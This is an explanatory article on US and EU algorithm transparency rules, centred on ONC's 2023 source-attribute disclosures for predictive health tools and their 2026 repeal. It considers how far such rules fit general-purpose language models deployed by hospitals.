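# Sector Rules on Algorithm Transparency as Templates for Deploying General-Purpose AI Models

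## What transparency rules ask for, and whom they bind

Algorithm transparency rules are laws and official guidance that require organisations to disclose how an algorithm works or monitor how well it performs. Such rules exist in health care, banking, lending and hiring. Regulators wrote most of them for software with one stated purpose, such as scoring a loan applicant or estimating a patient's risk of infection. Hospitals, banks and employers now also use general-purpose models, such as large language models, which are built to do many different tasks. How far the older rules can guide the deployment of these models depends on what each rule requires and which organisation must comply.

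The most detailed American template came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a voluntary certification programme for health records software. Its 2023 rule listed 31 items of information, called source attributes, for each predictive tool supplied with certified software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) repeals that list. The new rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect 60 days later, except for some amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) described the change as the elimination of AI "model cards", a term from machine learning research.

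### Four kinds of duty

Some rules require disclosure to the buyer or user of a tool, as ONC's did. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recounts that, from January 2025, certified software with a sepsis alert or a readmission score had to show its users who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. The software also had to show the tool's intended use, meaning what the maker says people should use it for. Intended use also often determines whether other laws apply, as when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether software is a medical device.

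Other rules require notice to the person affected. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice giving the main reasons. The applicant did not choose the scoring model and will probably never see its documentation, so a disclosure to the bank does not help her. Such notice is less common in health care. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites California, where hospitals with AI-assisted diagnostic tools are expected under state law to tell patients how the system works and what its risks are.

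Reporting to a regulator usually starts with something going wrong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a device manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries, while a distributor need only keep records. A malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications or to "otherwise perform as intended", where intended performance refers to the use on the label. This definition works for an infusion pump but is much harder to apply to a model with no labeled use.

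Monitoring after deployment is the duty to keep checking a model's performance, which can drift as the inputs, the users or the model change. The EU's AI Act defines a post-market monitoring system as the activities by which a maker collects and reviews experience with its product to spot any need for correction. US bank supervisors expect something similar from banks that use models, under the name of model risk management. Their current text, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency with two other agencies, covers validation and monitoring but excludes generative AI and sets no enforceable standard. Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that continuous surveillance was underused in hospitals.

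A single rule can mix these duties, and they are easy to confuse. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), which reproduces the text of the 2023 rule, has entries for how often someone checks a tool's validity and for its validity "in local data", the data of the hospital using it. The rule let the software mark the local results as unavailable, so a vendor could comply without anyone having measured them, even though the entries look like monitoring.

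### The model card

The idea behind ONC's list is a few years older than the rule. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine learning model should come with a one- to two-page record. They were thinking of cases like commercial face recognition, where errors that mostly affected darker-skinned women were discovered only after the products were in use. They noted that trained models came with very little documentation, whereas electronic components came with datasheets.

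The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as demographic groups or conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended-use section also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. The quantitative section breaks results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age together with sex. Mitchell and colleagues filled in example cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

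Each example performs a single task. The template lets a developer define the intended use as broadly as they like, so a general-purpose model can formally have a card. But the later sections are harder to complete, because error rates, decision thresholds and relevant groups all presuppose a task. A card for a model with thousands of possible tasks can report results only for the few its developer chose to test.

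Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would reach readers ranging from engineers and policymakers to people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format may suit practitioners and regulators better than it suits the people affected. ONC aimed its version at clinicians. According to Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, the agency thought of the disclosures as a "model card" or "nutrition label" and left the exact format to the software companies.

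### One output or many

The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example of what the health records rule was written to cover. Epic, a large supplier of health records software, sells it to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, version 2 combines 66 features of a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Each health system chooses the score that triggers an alert.

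Because the output is always the same kind of number, researchers can check it against what happened to the patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) did so for 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score's ability to separate patients who developed sepsis from those who did not ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With alerts set to catch that share, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters were sepsis, depending on the site. A vendor therefore could not give hospitals one accuracy figure to rely on, even for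 a tool with a single output.

A general-purpose model usually reaches a hospital through an application programming interface, or API. The hospital's software sends text to the model developer's servers, typically an instruction (the prompt) and a document, and receives text back. The same connection can be used for many different tasks. OpenAI says the uses of its ChatGPT for Healthcare product include drafting prior authorization letters to insurers, summarising patient information, reasoning through possible diagnoses and writing discharge instructions.

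Actual use looks much like that list. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that built a language model into its records system and ran it on its own servers. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documentation.

Accuracy then depends on the prompt as well as the model. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, had 23 language models assign urgency levels to the same 20 referral letters, first with a short prompt and then with a longer one that explained the local criteria and gave examples. Larger models did better with the short prompt but not with the long one, which also reduced the variance in accuracy between models more than fivefold. The model developer does not write that prompt and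 may never see it. Whoever combines the model, the prompt and the letters therefore has to measure triage accuracy, because the figure describes all three together.

### Three roles and their legal names

At least three kinds of organisation are involved in such a tool. The model developer trains the general-purpose model. An integrator builds someone else's model into a product and supplies it to others. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer, uses the system in its own work. The laws use their own terms for these roles, and some lack a term for one of them. The EU terms in the table come from the European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act.

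| Law | Model developer | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health records rule | No term of its own | "Developer of certified health IT" | "User" |
| US device reporting rule | No term, unless the model is itself a device | "Manufacturer" | "Device user facility" |
| EU AI Act | "Provider" of a general-purpose AI model | "Downstream provider" | "Deployer" |
| US bank guidance | Vendor or other third party | Vendor or other third party | "Banking organization" |

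In US health policy, a "provider" is a doctor or hospital, and therefore a deployer. The EU Act uses the word for a company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

Several rules bind the integrator, though people discuss them as rules for deployers. The clearest case is the health records rule, which was meant to inform hospitals but placed no duty on them. It covered tools that the software company supplied, and ONC (2024) explained that a tool counts as supplied if the company authored, developed or "explicitly offered" it. ONC's *Decision support interventions* adds that this holds even if another party made the tool. A records company that offered an outside laboratory's language model would thus have had to make the disclosures for any predictive tool it built on that model, while the laboratory would have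 had no duties under the rule. The rule did not cover tools that hospitals built for themselves, as the Bipartisan Policy Center noted, and in general it did not cover third-party tools.

The EU Act puts duties on deployers, but it makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring, and the deployer depends on the provider's instructions for use. (Many of the duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed them, including those for AI in employment and credit assessment.) Bank guidance, by contrast, addresses the bank itself, even for models bought from a vendor.

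An organisation can also be both a provider and a deployer. The EU definition of a provider includes a body that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and "putting into service" includes first use by the body itself. A hospital that integrates a model into its own workflow may therefore be both.

### A hospital group and one model

A hospital group might pay for API access to a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market. Its specialists receive referral letters from family doctors, mostly in free text. The group's IT staff have written a prompt that makes the model summarise each letter and propose one of five urgency levels, from "see within a day" to "see within a year". A clinician accepts or changes the proposal. Under the same contract, staff use the model to answer general questions and to draft appeal letters to insurers that have refused to pay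 for treatment. Here the group is both deployer and integrator. If its medical-records vendor supplied the referral tool instead, the vendor would be the integrator.

The danger in this example is that a patient whose letter gets too low a level may wait months with a disease that damages joints or eyesight. Human triage is imperfect too, as the four rheumatologists in Roberts's study chose the same level in only half of the cases. The best models matched the doctors' agreed answer in 18 of 20 cases, though some models rated urgent patients too low. However, the letters were invented, and for eight of them Roberts accepted either of two neighbouring levels as correct. His results make the hospital group's plan plausible but don't establish that it would be safe with real letters.

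Of the group's three uses, only the referral tool has a purpose specific enough to write on a label. The appeal letters have a looser purpose, and the general questions have none.

### Three tests for each duty

Three questions help to decide whether a duty written for a one-purpose tool would work for this hospital group.

The party bound by a transparency duty may not be able to obtain the information it must disclose. The model developer knows the training data, the prompt's writer knows what it says, and the hospital knows its patients' outcomes. Even Mitchell and colleagues, writing about models much smaller than today's, conceded that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". The EU Act tries to move some information down the supply chain. According to a summary by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, Annex XII sets out the documentation that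 providers of general-purpose models must give to downstream providers who integrate them. A hospital that only uses a finished product is not among those recipients.

Information about a model can become inaccurate after an update. At the same four health systems, version 1 of Epic's sepsis model scored between 0.65 and 0.84, while version 2 scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same scale. A card for one version would therefore mislead users of the other, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025. A hospital knows when it replaces a sepsis model, but if it uses a model through an API, the developer can alter or retire a version on its own schedule. The hospital's IT staff can also rewrite the prompt in an afternoon.

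Disclosure affects patients only if someone who reads it acts differently. The Bipartisan Policy Center observed that the 2023 rule left hospitals and doctors to interpret the cards and judge whether to trust a tool. Evidence from outside medicine is limited but not entirely discouraging. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, though downloading a model is very different from changing a clinical decision. Monitoring that relies on voluntary feedback has a similar weakness. At the hospital Yuksel describes, clinicians sent in less feedback after the assistant moved from a one-month pilot with 28 physicians to routine use across the hospital, and Yuksel concluded that automated monitoring would have to make up for the lost feedback.

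## The health records rule of 2023 and its 31 disclosures

The list of source attributes comes from the HTI-1 rule, which ONC finalized in December 2023 and published on 9 January 2024. Much of the rule concerned data standards and the exchange of records. Its AI provisions, which applied to records vendors from 1 January 2025, replaced an older requirement on clinical decision support, software that gives doctors and nurses alerts, reminders and advice.

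### Why a voluntary programme reached most hospitals

No law requires a software company to seek ONC certification, but its customers have a financial reason to want it. The Bipartisan Policy Center explains that Congress requires certain doctors and hospitals in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, to use certified software. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* states that certified products support the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

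ONC tied the AI provisions to this system through the definition of a "Base EHR", a minimum set of functions for an electronic health record. Medicare's payment policy refers to that definition, as ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) pointed out while the rule was still a proposal. Until the end of 2024 a product could meet the definition with the older decision support functions, but from January 2025 it needed the new ones. A vendor that ignored them could have put its customers' payments at risk.

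The 96% figure is the share of hospitals with certified software. The share that had predictive tools with disclosures attached may have been lower, because a vendor could get certified without supplying any such tool. Checks on compliance were also light. In a guide for software companies, ONC (2024) explained that a vendor only had to attest to its certification body that it met the AI requirements, with no test procedure.

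### A definition based on how a tool works

The rule called each tool it covered a "predictive decision support intervention". ONC defines this as technology that helps people make decisions by using algorithms or models that have learned relationships from training data. The output can be a prediction, a classification, a recommendation, an evaluation or an analysis.

Such a tool differs from an ordinary alert because it learns from data, but it need not be complicated. When ONC published the rule, it said that a sepsis model that learned from past records would probably count, as would a kidney function equation that researchers fitted to patient data. The SOFA index, a common score of organ failure, would not, because experts agreed on its rules. The definition covered software that learned to route patients' messages from who had answered similar ones, but not software that routed them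 by fixed rules. ONC also excluded unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without a known outcome to predict. It reasoned that nobody could properly judge whether the output was accurate or fair without an outcome to compare it against.

The rule applied to tools regardless of their level of risk. Several commenters had asked ONC to cover only high-risk tools or only clinical decisions, and some wanted it to exempt devices that the FDA had already authorised, but ONC refused. It gave the example of appointment scheduling, citing research on racial bias in scheduling models, and argued that a tool for predicting missed appointments may pose little risk in any one case and still affect the care of millions of people.

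Intended use did not limit the definition either. The draft had covered technology "intended to support decision-making", and the final text dropped "intended to", although ONC said the two versions were not markedly different. A vendor could not avoid the duties by calling its product an administrative aid. However, vendors judged for themselves whether their products met the definition, and ONC did not rule on individual products.

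### Large language models

Some commenters worried that the definition would cover developers of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. ONC kept large language models in the definition, provided that they support decisions. Its example was a model that drafts clinical notes, which supports a decision about what to document. The hospital group's referral tool would clearly meet this low bar, and drafting appeal letters might too.

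ONC also had a technical argument for treating language models differently from unsupervised ones. A language model typically learns by predicting the next word of a text, and because the text contains the right answer, ONC reasoned that people can "readily" assess the accuracy of its predictions. But a hospital can infer little from that accuracy about whether the model will give a referral letter the right urgency level. ONC allowed for this problem by adding that evaluation for a specific use "may also be beneficial", and it agreed with commenters that language models need evaluation in the context of each use.

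The rule's questions about training data suited these models less well. If a language model took only free text as input, ONC let the vendor state that variables such as race, language and social circumstances were not in the training data. That statement could mislead readers, because free text in medical records often mentions a patient's ethnicity, language or housing.

### Only tools that the vendor supplied

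ONC originally proposed to cover any predictive tool that a vendor's software "enables or interfaces with". Vendors objected that they could not know which tools their customers had connected and had no contract with many of the companies whose information they would need. ONC agreed and limited the disclosure duty to tools that the vendor supplied as part of its certified product. A tool from the vendor's subsidiary counted as the vendor's own.

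The duty did not cover other tools, even if their results appeared on the vendor's own screens. *HHS Finalizes Regulation of Certain AI*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, adds that the rule did not cover AI that health insurers use to approve or refuse treatment.

The hospital group wrote its own prompt and bought access to the model directly, so nobody would have had to disclose anything about the referral tool to its clinicians. If its records vendor had sold it the same tool, the vendor would have had to address all 31 items, though the risk to a patient with an urgent letter would be the same. ONC recognised that transparency could also help with tools that hospitals build themselves, because the clinicians who use them may know nothing about how colleagues developed or tested them. It required certified software to include fields for all 31 items, which hospitals could choose to fill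 in.

### Nine groups of information

The table lists the items in the regulation's order, in simplified wording. The right-hand column lists those that the software could mark as having no information available.

| Group | Items | Could be unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer's name and contact details; source of funding for the technical work; what value the tool produces; type of output, such as a prediction or a recommendation | None |
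| Purpose | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in decisions, such as informing or replacing clinical management | None |
| Out-of-scope use | Tasks, situations or populations that call for caution; known risks, limitations and inappropriate uses or settings | None |
| Development and inputs | Criteria for including and excluding training data; which of nine personal and social variables the tool uses; how well the training data represent different groups; relevance of the training data to the intended setting | None |
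| Fairness process | Developer's approach to making the output fair; methods for managing or reducing bias | None |
| External validation | Source or setting of the outside data; who ran the test; how well those data represent different groups; how the test worked | All four |
| Performance measures | Validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness in outside data; references to studies of the tool's effect on patient outcomes | Both outside-data results and the outcome studies |
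| Maintenance | How and how often someone monitors validity; validity in local data; how and how often someone monitors fairness; fairness in local data | Both local-data results |
| Update schedule | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance after finding a problem | Both |

The nine variables in the development group are race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social determinants of health (such as access to food) and health status assessments (such as disability). A vendor had to disclose whether its tool used any of these but did not have to disclose its other inputs. The vendor of a sepsis score with 66 features could therefore keep most of them secret.

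Some companies feared for their trade secrets, and ONC replied that vendors did not have to disclose a model's parameters or exactly how they had defined its inputs. It had drawn the items from 17 existing sets of guidelines for reporting on models, and it argued that medical journals already expected much of the same information from researchers. It asked about the nine variables because a doctor deciding whether to rely on a prediction may need to know that the developer trained the tool mostly on one racial group.

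The performance group separates internal tests from external ones. A developer usually holds back some records from the hospitals that supplied its training data and tests the model on those. An external test uses patients from somewhere else, so it is a better guide to how the model will perform at a hospital that had no part in its development.

ONC did not specify how vendors should measure validity or fairness, and it set no minimum score. One vendor could report how well its tool ranked patients by risk while another reported the share of its alerts that were correct, leaving a buyer unable to compare them. ONC wanted industry and professional associations to settle these questions for each use. It gave the example of a cancer specialists' society that might recommend a way to measure fairness in a tool that predicts melanoma.

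### What a vendor could leave blank

Of the 31 items, 20 had to be complete and up to date for every predictive tool that the vendor supplied. For the other 11, the software could show that the information was not available. ONC did not require vendors to run external tests or measure local performance to fill in these items, but a vendor that learned of a result, such as one from a fairness test at a customer's hospital, had to add it.

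ONC also allowed some leeway on the compulsory items. Vendors' software often includes published formulas such as LACE+, which estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital after discharge. A vendor that has no access to the data behind such a formula cannot describe the patients in it. ONC said the vendor could instead state that the information was unavailable and that nobody could recreate it.

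The compulsory items mostly described a tool as its developer built it. Information on whether the tool worked on a hospital's own patients, or improved their health, was optional. ONC still expected disclosure to encourage more frequent and better-documented local evaluations.

### Example entries for a sepsis score

The rule required "plain language descriptions", which ONC explained as language that the intended audience can readily understand and use. A vendor could meet that requirement and still say very little. The entries below use Epic's sepsis score to illustrate the difference between a description that says very little and an informative one. They are not Epic's own text. The figures come from Wong and colleagues for version 2, and the nurse's role is invented.

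| Source attribute | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value produced | "Sepsis risk score" | "A score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates it every 15 minutes." |
| Role in decisions | "Supports clinicians" | "Informs. After an alert, a nurse examines the patient. The score does not order tests or start treatment." |
| Known limitations | "Use clinical judgement" | "At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters are not sepsis." |
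| Validity in outside data | "Up to 0.92" | "0.82 to 0.92 at four US health systems (227,091 encounters), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each system first tuned the model to its own past patients." |
| Validity in local data (University of Michigan) | "Not available" | "0.82 at this hospital. An alert threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases." |

The tuning detail matters because a hospital that installs the model without tuning it can't assume it will get the same results. The local entry is the one that would help Michigan's staff choose a threshold.

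A fairness entry needs similar care. For a sepsis score, it could give the share of cases the tool catches among men and among women, or among patients of different ethnic groups. It could also give the number of patients behind each figure, since a hospital would learn very little from a rate based on 20 patients.

### Editing the entries and recording feedback

Certified software had to let selected hospital staff edit the entries for any predictive tool, including those the vendor had written, and create new fields. ONC gave the example of a hospital that tests a model during installation and again three months later without telling the vendor. Its staff could replace the old local result with the new one, and the vendor would not be responsible for the accuracy of the change. ONC also thought extra fields would be useful for language models, for which it expected new measures to emerge.

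The regulation required access to the entries only for "a limited set of identified users", whereas anyone can read a nutrition label. Each hospital chose these users, and ONC suggested administrators and some front-line clinicians. A nurse who received a sepsis alert might therefore have been unable to open the information about the model that produced it.

The rule also required a feedback function for what ONC called evidence-based interventions, such as a reminder that follows a clinical guideline, but not for predictive tools. These interventions had their own list of 13 source attributes. The software had to be able to record the advice, the clinician's action and any comment, along with the user, date and location. It also had to let the hospital export the data for analysis, although nobody had to leave feedback.

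The rule did not require such a function for a sepsis score trained on patient records. The omission is strange because ONC warned that inaccuracies and bias are likely to appear after a predictive algorithm goes into use. A hospital that wanted to track how often its doctors overrode the score would have had to arrange that separately.

### Risk management and its public summary

The source attributes describe a tool. ONC did not think these descriptions were enough for users to judge whether they could trust it, so it added a separate duty covering how the vendor managed the tool's risks. The regulation called this duty intervention risk management and applied it to each predictive tool the vendor supplied.

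The regulation required the vendor to analyse the tool's risks in terms of validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and to take steps to reduce the risks it found. The vendor also needed governance policies and controls for the tool, including rules for acquiring, managing and using data. For a sepsis score, the vendor might identify the risk that frequent false alarms lead nurses to ignore alerts. It might then raise the alert threshold, and its governance policies would specify who has the authority to change the threshold.

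ONC did not prescribe a method, and a vendor could examine one tool more rigorously than another. For ideas, it referred vendors to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. It suggested bank guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for third-party models. A vendor that built a product on an outside language model had to analyse the risks of its own product, but it did not have to review other companies' risk management information, including the model developer's safety work.

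Every vendor with a predictive tool had to publish a summary of these practices at a link anyone could open without registering. The certification body reviewed the summary before certifying the product, then posted the summary on the public list of certified software. Vendors could leave out code, details of how they had tuned the model and their reasons for choosing particular variables. ONC let them decide how much else to include.

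The rule thus gave the public a right to read about a vendor's risk management, but it gave only the selected users at each hospital access to the source attributes. A patient who wanted to know how accurate a sepsis score was would have had to ask the hospital. Some vendors may have gone further than the rule required. For example, the *Decision Support Interventions Disclosure* from EHRYourWay, a smaller records company, presents source attributes and risk management practices together on a public web page.

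### Templates from Duke and the Coalition for Health AI

ONC did not prescribe a layout for the source attributes because it saw no consensus on one, and it invited industry and researchers to develop standards. One candidate was the "Model Facts" label, a one-page summary for clinicians that researchers at Duke University proposed in 2020, using a sepsis model as the example. ONC cited their paper among the guidelines that informed its list of attributes. Duke later revised the label to cover the rule's source attributes.

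The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, released a draft "applied model card" in 2024 that also drew on ONC's categories. A vendor could use either format to organise the information it had to disclose. Both are voluntary, so hospitals can keep asking vendors for them after the repeal.

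## Whether the health records disclosures were used, and why they were repealed

Hospitals already received some documentation with their predictive tools before 2025, but it left a lot out. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, compared documents for 12 Epic models with 15 guidelines on what developers should report. The documents covered a median of 39% of the requested items. Some of the guidelines are meant for researchers who publish in journals, so a vendor was unlikely to meet them all.

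An outside test of Epic's sepsis score showed why a hospital might want more than the vendor's own figures. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of the score on 38,455 hospital stays. Its area under the curve, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Epic's documents had listed 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it flagged 18% of all stays.

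Many hospitals did not run tests like Michigan's. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those used models from their records vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run these tests, which suggests that poorer hospitals depended more on what the vendor told them. A later ONC brief gave 2024 figures of 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, though the two analyses may have counted testing differently.

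All these figures predate the disclosures, so they can't show whether the rule changed anything. No published study seems to have measured how fully vendors completed the attributes after January 2025 or how often anyone read them. ONC knew of no evidence of use when it proposed the repeal, and California's attorney general cited none when he defended the rule two months later.

### What HTI-5 removes

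ONC (2025) published its proposal, known as HTI-5, on 29 December 2025, when the disclosure duties had applied for just under a year. The AI provisions were a small part of the proposal, which would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, including every one on privacy and security. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that the final version removes only 14 and revises seven. According to Pennic, the privacy and security requirements survived. ONC therefore dropped parts of its plan after the comment period but still repealed the AI disclosures.

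The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but it did not specifically mention the AI disclosures.

The 2023 requirements formally apply until the repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by Congress's audit office. Vendors will then no longer have to supply source attributes, let hospital staff edit them, or analyse and manage the risks of their predictive tools. The repeal also removes the 13 attributes for evidence-based interventions, such as guideline reminders.

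The proposal would keep the decision support criterion in a shorter form. Certified software would still have to let users activate both evidence-based and predictive tools. It would also have to keep the feedback function but, as now, only for evidence-based interventions. A hospital could therefore lose the description of its sepsis score without gaining any built-in way to record how clinicians respond to it.

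ONC gave a political reason alongside its practical ones. In January 2025 the new administration revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and told agencies to review what they had done under it. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the disclosures more than six months before that order was issued, but noted that the two had similar aims. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta, replied that an executive order cannot by itself justify repealing a rule. It cited court decisions holding that an agency carrying out a president's order must still meet the usual legal standards for making rules.

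### Whether anyone read the attributes

ONC's main practical argument was that no one was using the disclosures. It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals decide whether to use a tool. Only a year earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had encouraged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software vendors.

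The evidence behind this reversal was weak. ONC claimed that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. Its source was a letter that the vendors' association sent in April 2025, little more than three months after the duties began. The vendors had to write the disclosures, and their letter was a list of suggestions for deregulation. They may still have been right about clinicians, since a nurse who receives a sepsis alert has a patient to examine and is unlikely to stop and read about training data.

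The absence of public evidence that anyone used the attributes shows very little, because staff would have read them inside their hospital's own software and the 2023 rule did not require anyone to count or report views. ONC could not tell an entry that nobody opened from one that a purchasing committee studied before signing a contract.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of comments opposed the removal, and that some identified hospital governance, procurement and safety committees as the main readers of the attributes. Such a committee could use them to question a vendor before a tool went live, and later to compare the vendor's promises with the results. It might need to open them only a few times, but if the hospital group were buying its referral tool from its records vendor, one careful reading before purchase could affect every patient whose letter went through the tool.

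California had some evidence that hospitals lacked this kind of information. In August 2022 its attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they bought. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether bias persisted.

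The inquiry began more than two years before the disclosures did, so although it shows a need for information, it cannot show that the attributes met that need. California also said that providers had told it they wanted clear information from vendors, but it did not say how many providers or whether they had used the attributes.

The California letter also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, the group behind the "applied model card". The survey received more than 150 responses from members, including health systems, technology companies and universities, and about 90% rated transparency as important. Support was particularly high for disclosing a model's limitations and for testing it for bias under real conditions. However, members of a coalition that promotes model cards are likely to favour transparency, and the survey measured only their opinions. The card's use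 in 36 health systems, which California also cited, is better evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that a card changed a purchase or a treatment.

The committee argument is persuasive about who would benefit from disclosure. Neither side had enough evidence to settle whether committees read the attributes. ONC could have looked for that evidence by asking a sample of hospitals.

### The missing benefits

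When ONC adopted the disclosures, it estimated that they could save up to $3 billion over ten years by improving sepsis detection alone. It expected hospitals to use the information to choose more sensitive models, which would catch more cases. In the 2025 proposal, it reported finding no research showing any improvement in how hospitals evaluated or used AI. It also had no public evidence that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients.

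One year was a short time to look for such effects. A hospital would have to read the entries, compare products, replace a model and then treat enough patients for researchers to detect a difference. Hospitals change these tools slowly, and many were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis score in August 2025.

ONC's estimate also depended on hospitals being able to tell which model was more sensitive. Outside and local results were optional and there were no common measures, so even with more time, a hospital choosing between two sepsis scores might have found no figures it could compare.

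California argued that ONC should improve the cards if providers found them hard to use. It also warned that vendors can mislead their customers, citing a 2024 settlement between Texas and a health care AI company accused of making false claims about its products. The same risk existed under the repealed rule, since vendors only had to attest that they complied.

The best example of what a disclosure might achieve is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to select patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science*, which California described in its letter, found that the algorithm was far less likely to select Black patients. The algorithm used patients' health care costs to estimate their medical needs. Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

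Under the 2023 rule, a vendor supplying such a tool with certified software would have had to state what value the tool produced. An entry such as "predicted health care costs" could have alerted a reader who understood why cost is a poor measure of need, but "care management risk score" would have hidden the problem.

Records of how a tool performs in use can reveal problems more directly. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. These figures come from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The records also show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late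 decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. No source attribute would have contained the approval rates, because they come from comparing the tool's output with clinicians' decisions on real cases.

### Unequal rules and the burden on vendors

Vendors also objected that ONC regulated them but not many other companies that sold similar AI to hospitals. ONC agreed this was a problem but said it lacked the legal power to treat similar technologies alike. A records vendor had to describe its own sepsis score, while a start-up could sell a rival score directly to the same hospital without disclosing anything under the rule.

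California answered that certification still influenced the whole market because nearly all hospitals used certified software. It accused ONC of following a "lowest common denominator" theory. The repeal treats the two companies equally, but the hospital now has no right to information from either.

This objection is the most relevant to general-purpose models. A duty that applies only to records vendors does not cover tools like the hospital group's, and it could encourage hospitals to get AI from companies with no disclosure duties. Fixing that would require a rule that applies whenever such a tool is used, or one that binds the hospital itself, and ONC's certification programme could not impose either.

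Finally, ONC argued that the requirements held back innovation. Vendors had told the agency that the duties were burdensome and harmful to growth. But ONC's most specific example was a separate requirement that certified software support predictive tools using any item in a standard set of health data, including a patient's phone number and the type of phone. ONC thought such items were unlikely to be useful and proposed a shorter list. The shorter list would have reduced the burden without affecting the source attributes.

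The savings estimate doesn't show what the attributes cost either, because it covers all the criteria that HTI-5 removes or revises, many of which have nothing to do with AI. The estimated total is $1.55 billion, which Pennic explains as annual savings of $108.1 million continuing indefinitely, discounted at 7% a year.

California argued that transparency could help innovation by making test results easier to share and giving hospitals more confidence to adopt AI, but it offered no measurements of that effect. Its point about who does the work was stronger, because a hospital that still needs the information must now negotiate for it or test the tool. A vendor can write one description for all its customers, whereas hospitals may each have to investigate the same tool separately.

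### ONC's reply to the comments

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC accepted in the final rule that transparency was valuable but removed the requirements anyway. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

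The point about clinicians does not answer the commenters' argument about committees, which would consult the information before a tool reached any patients.

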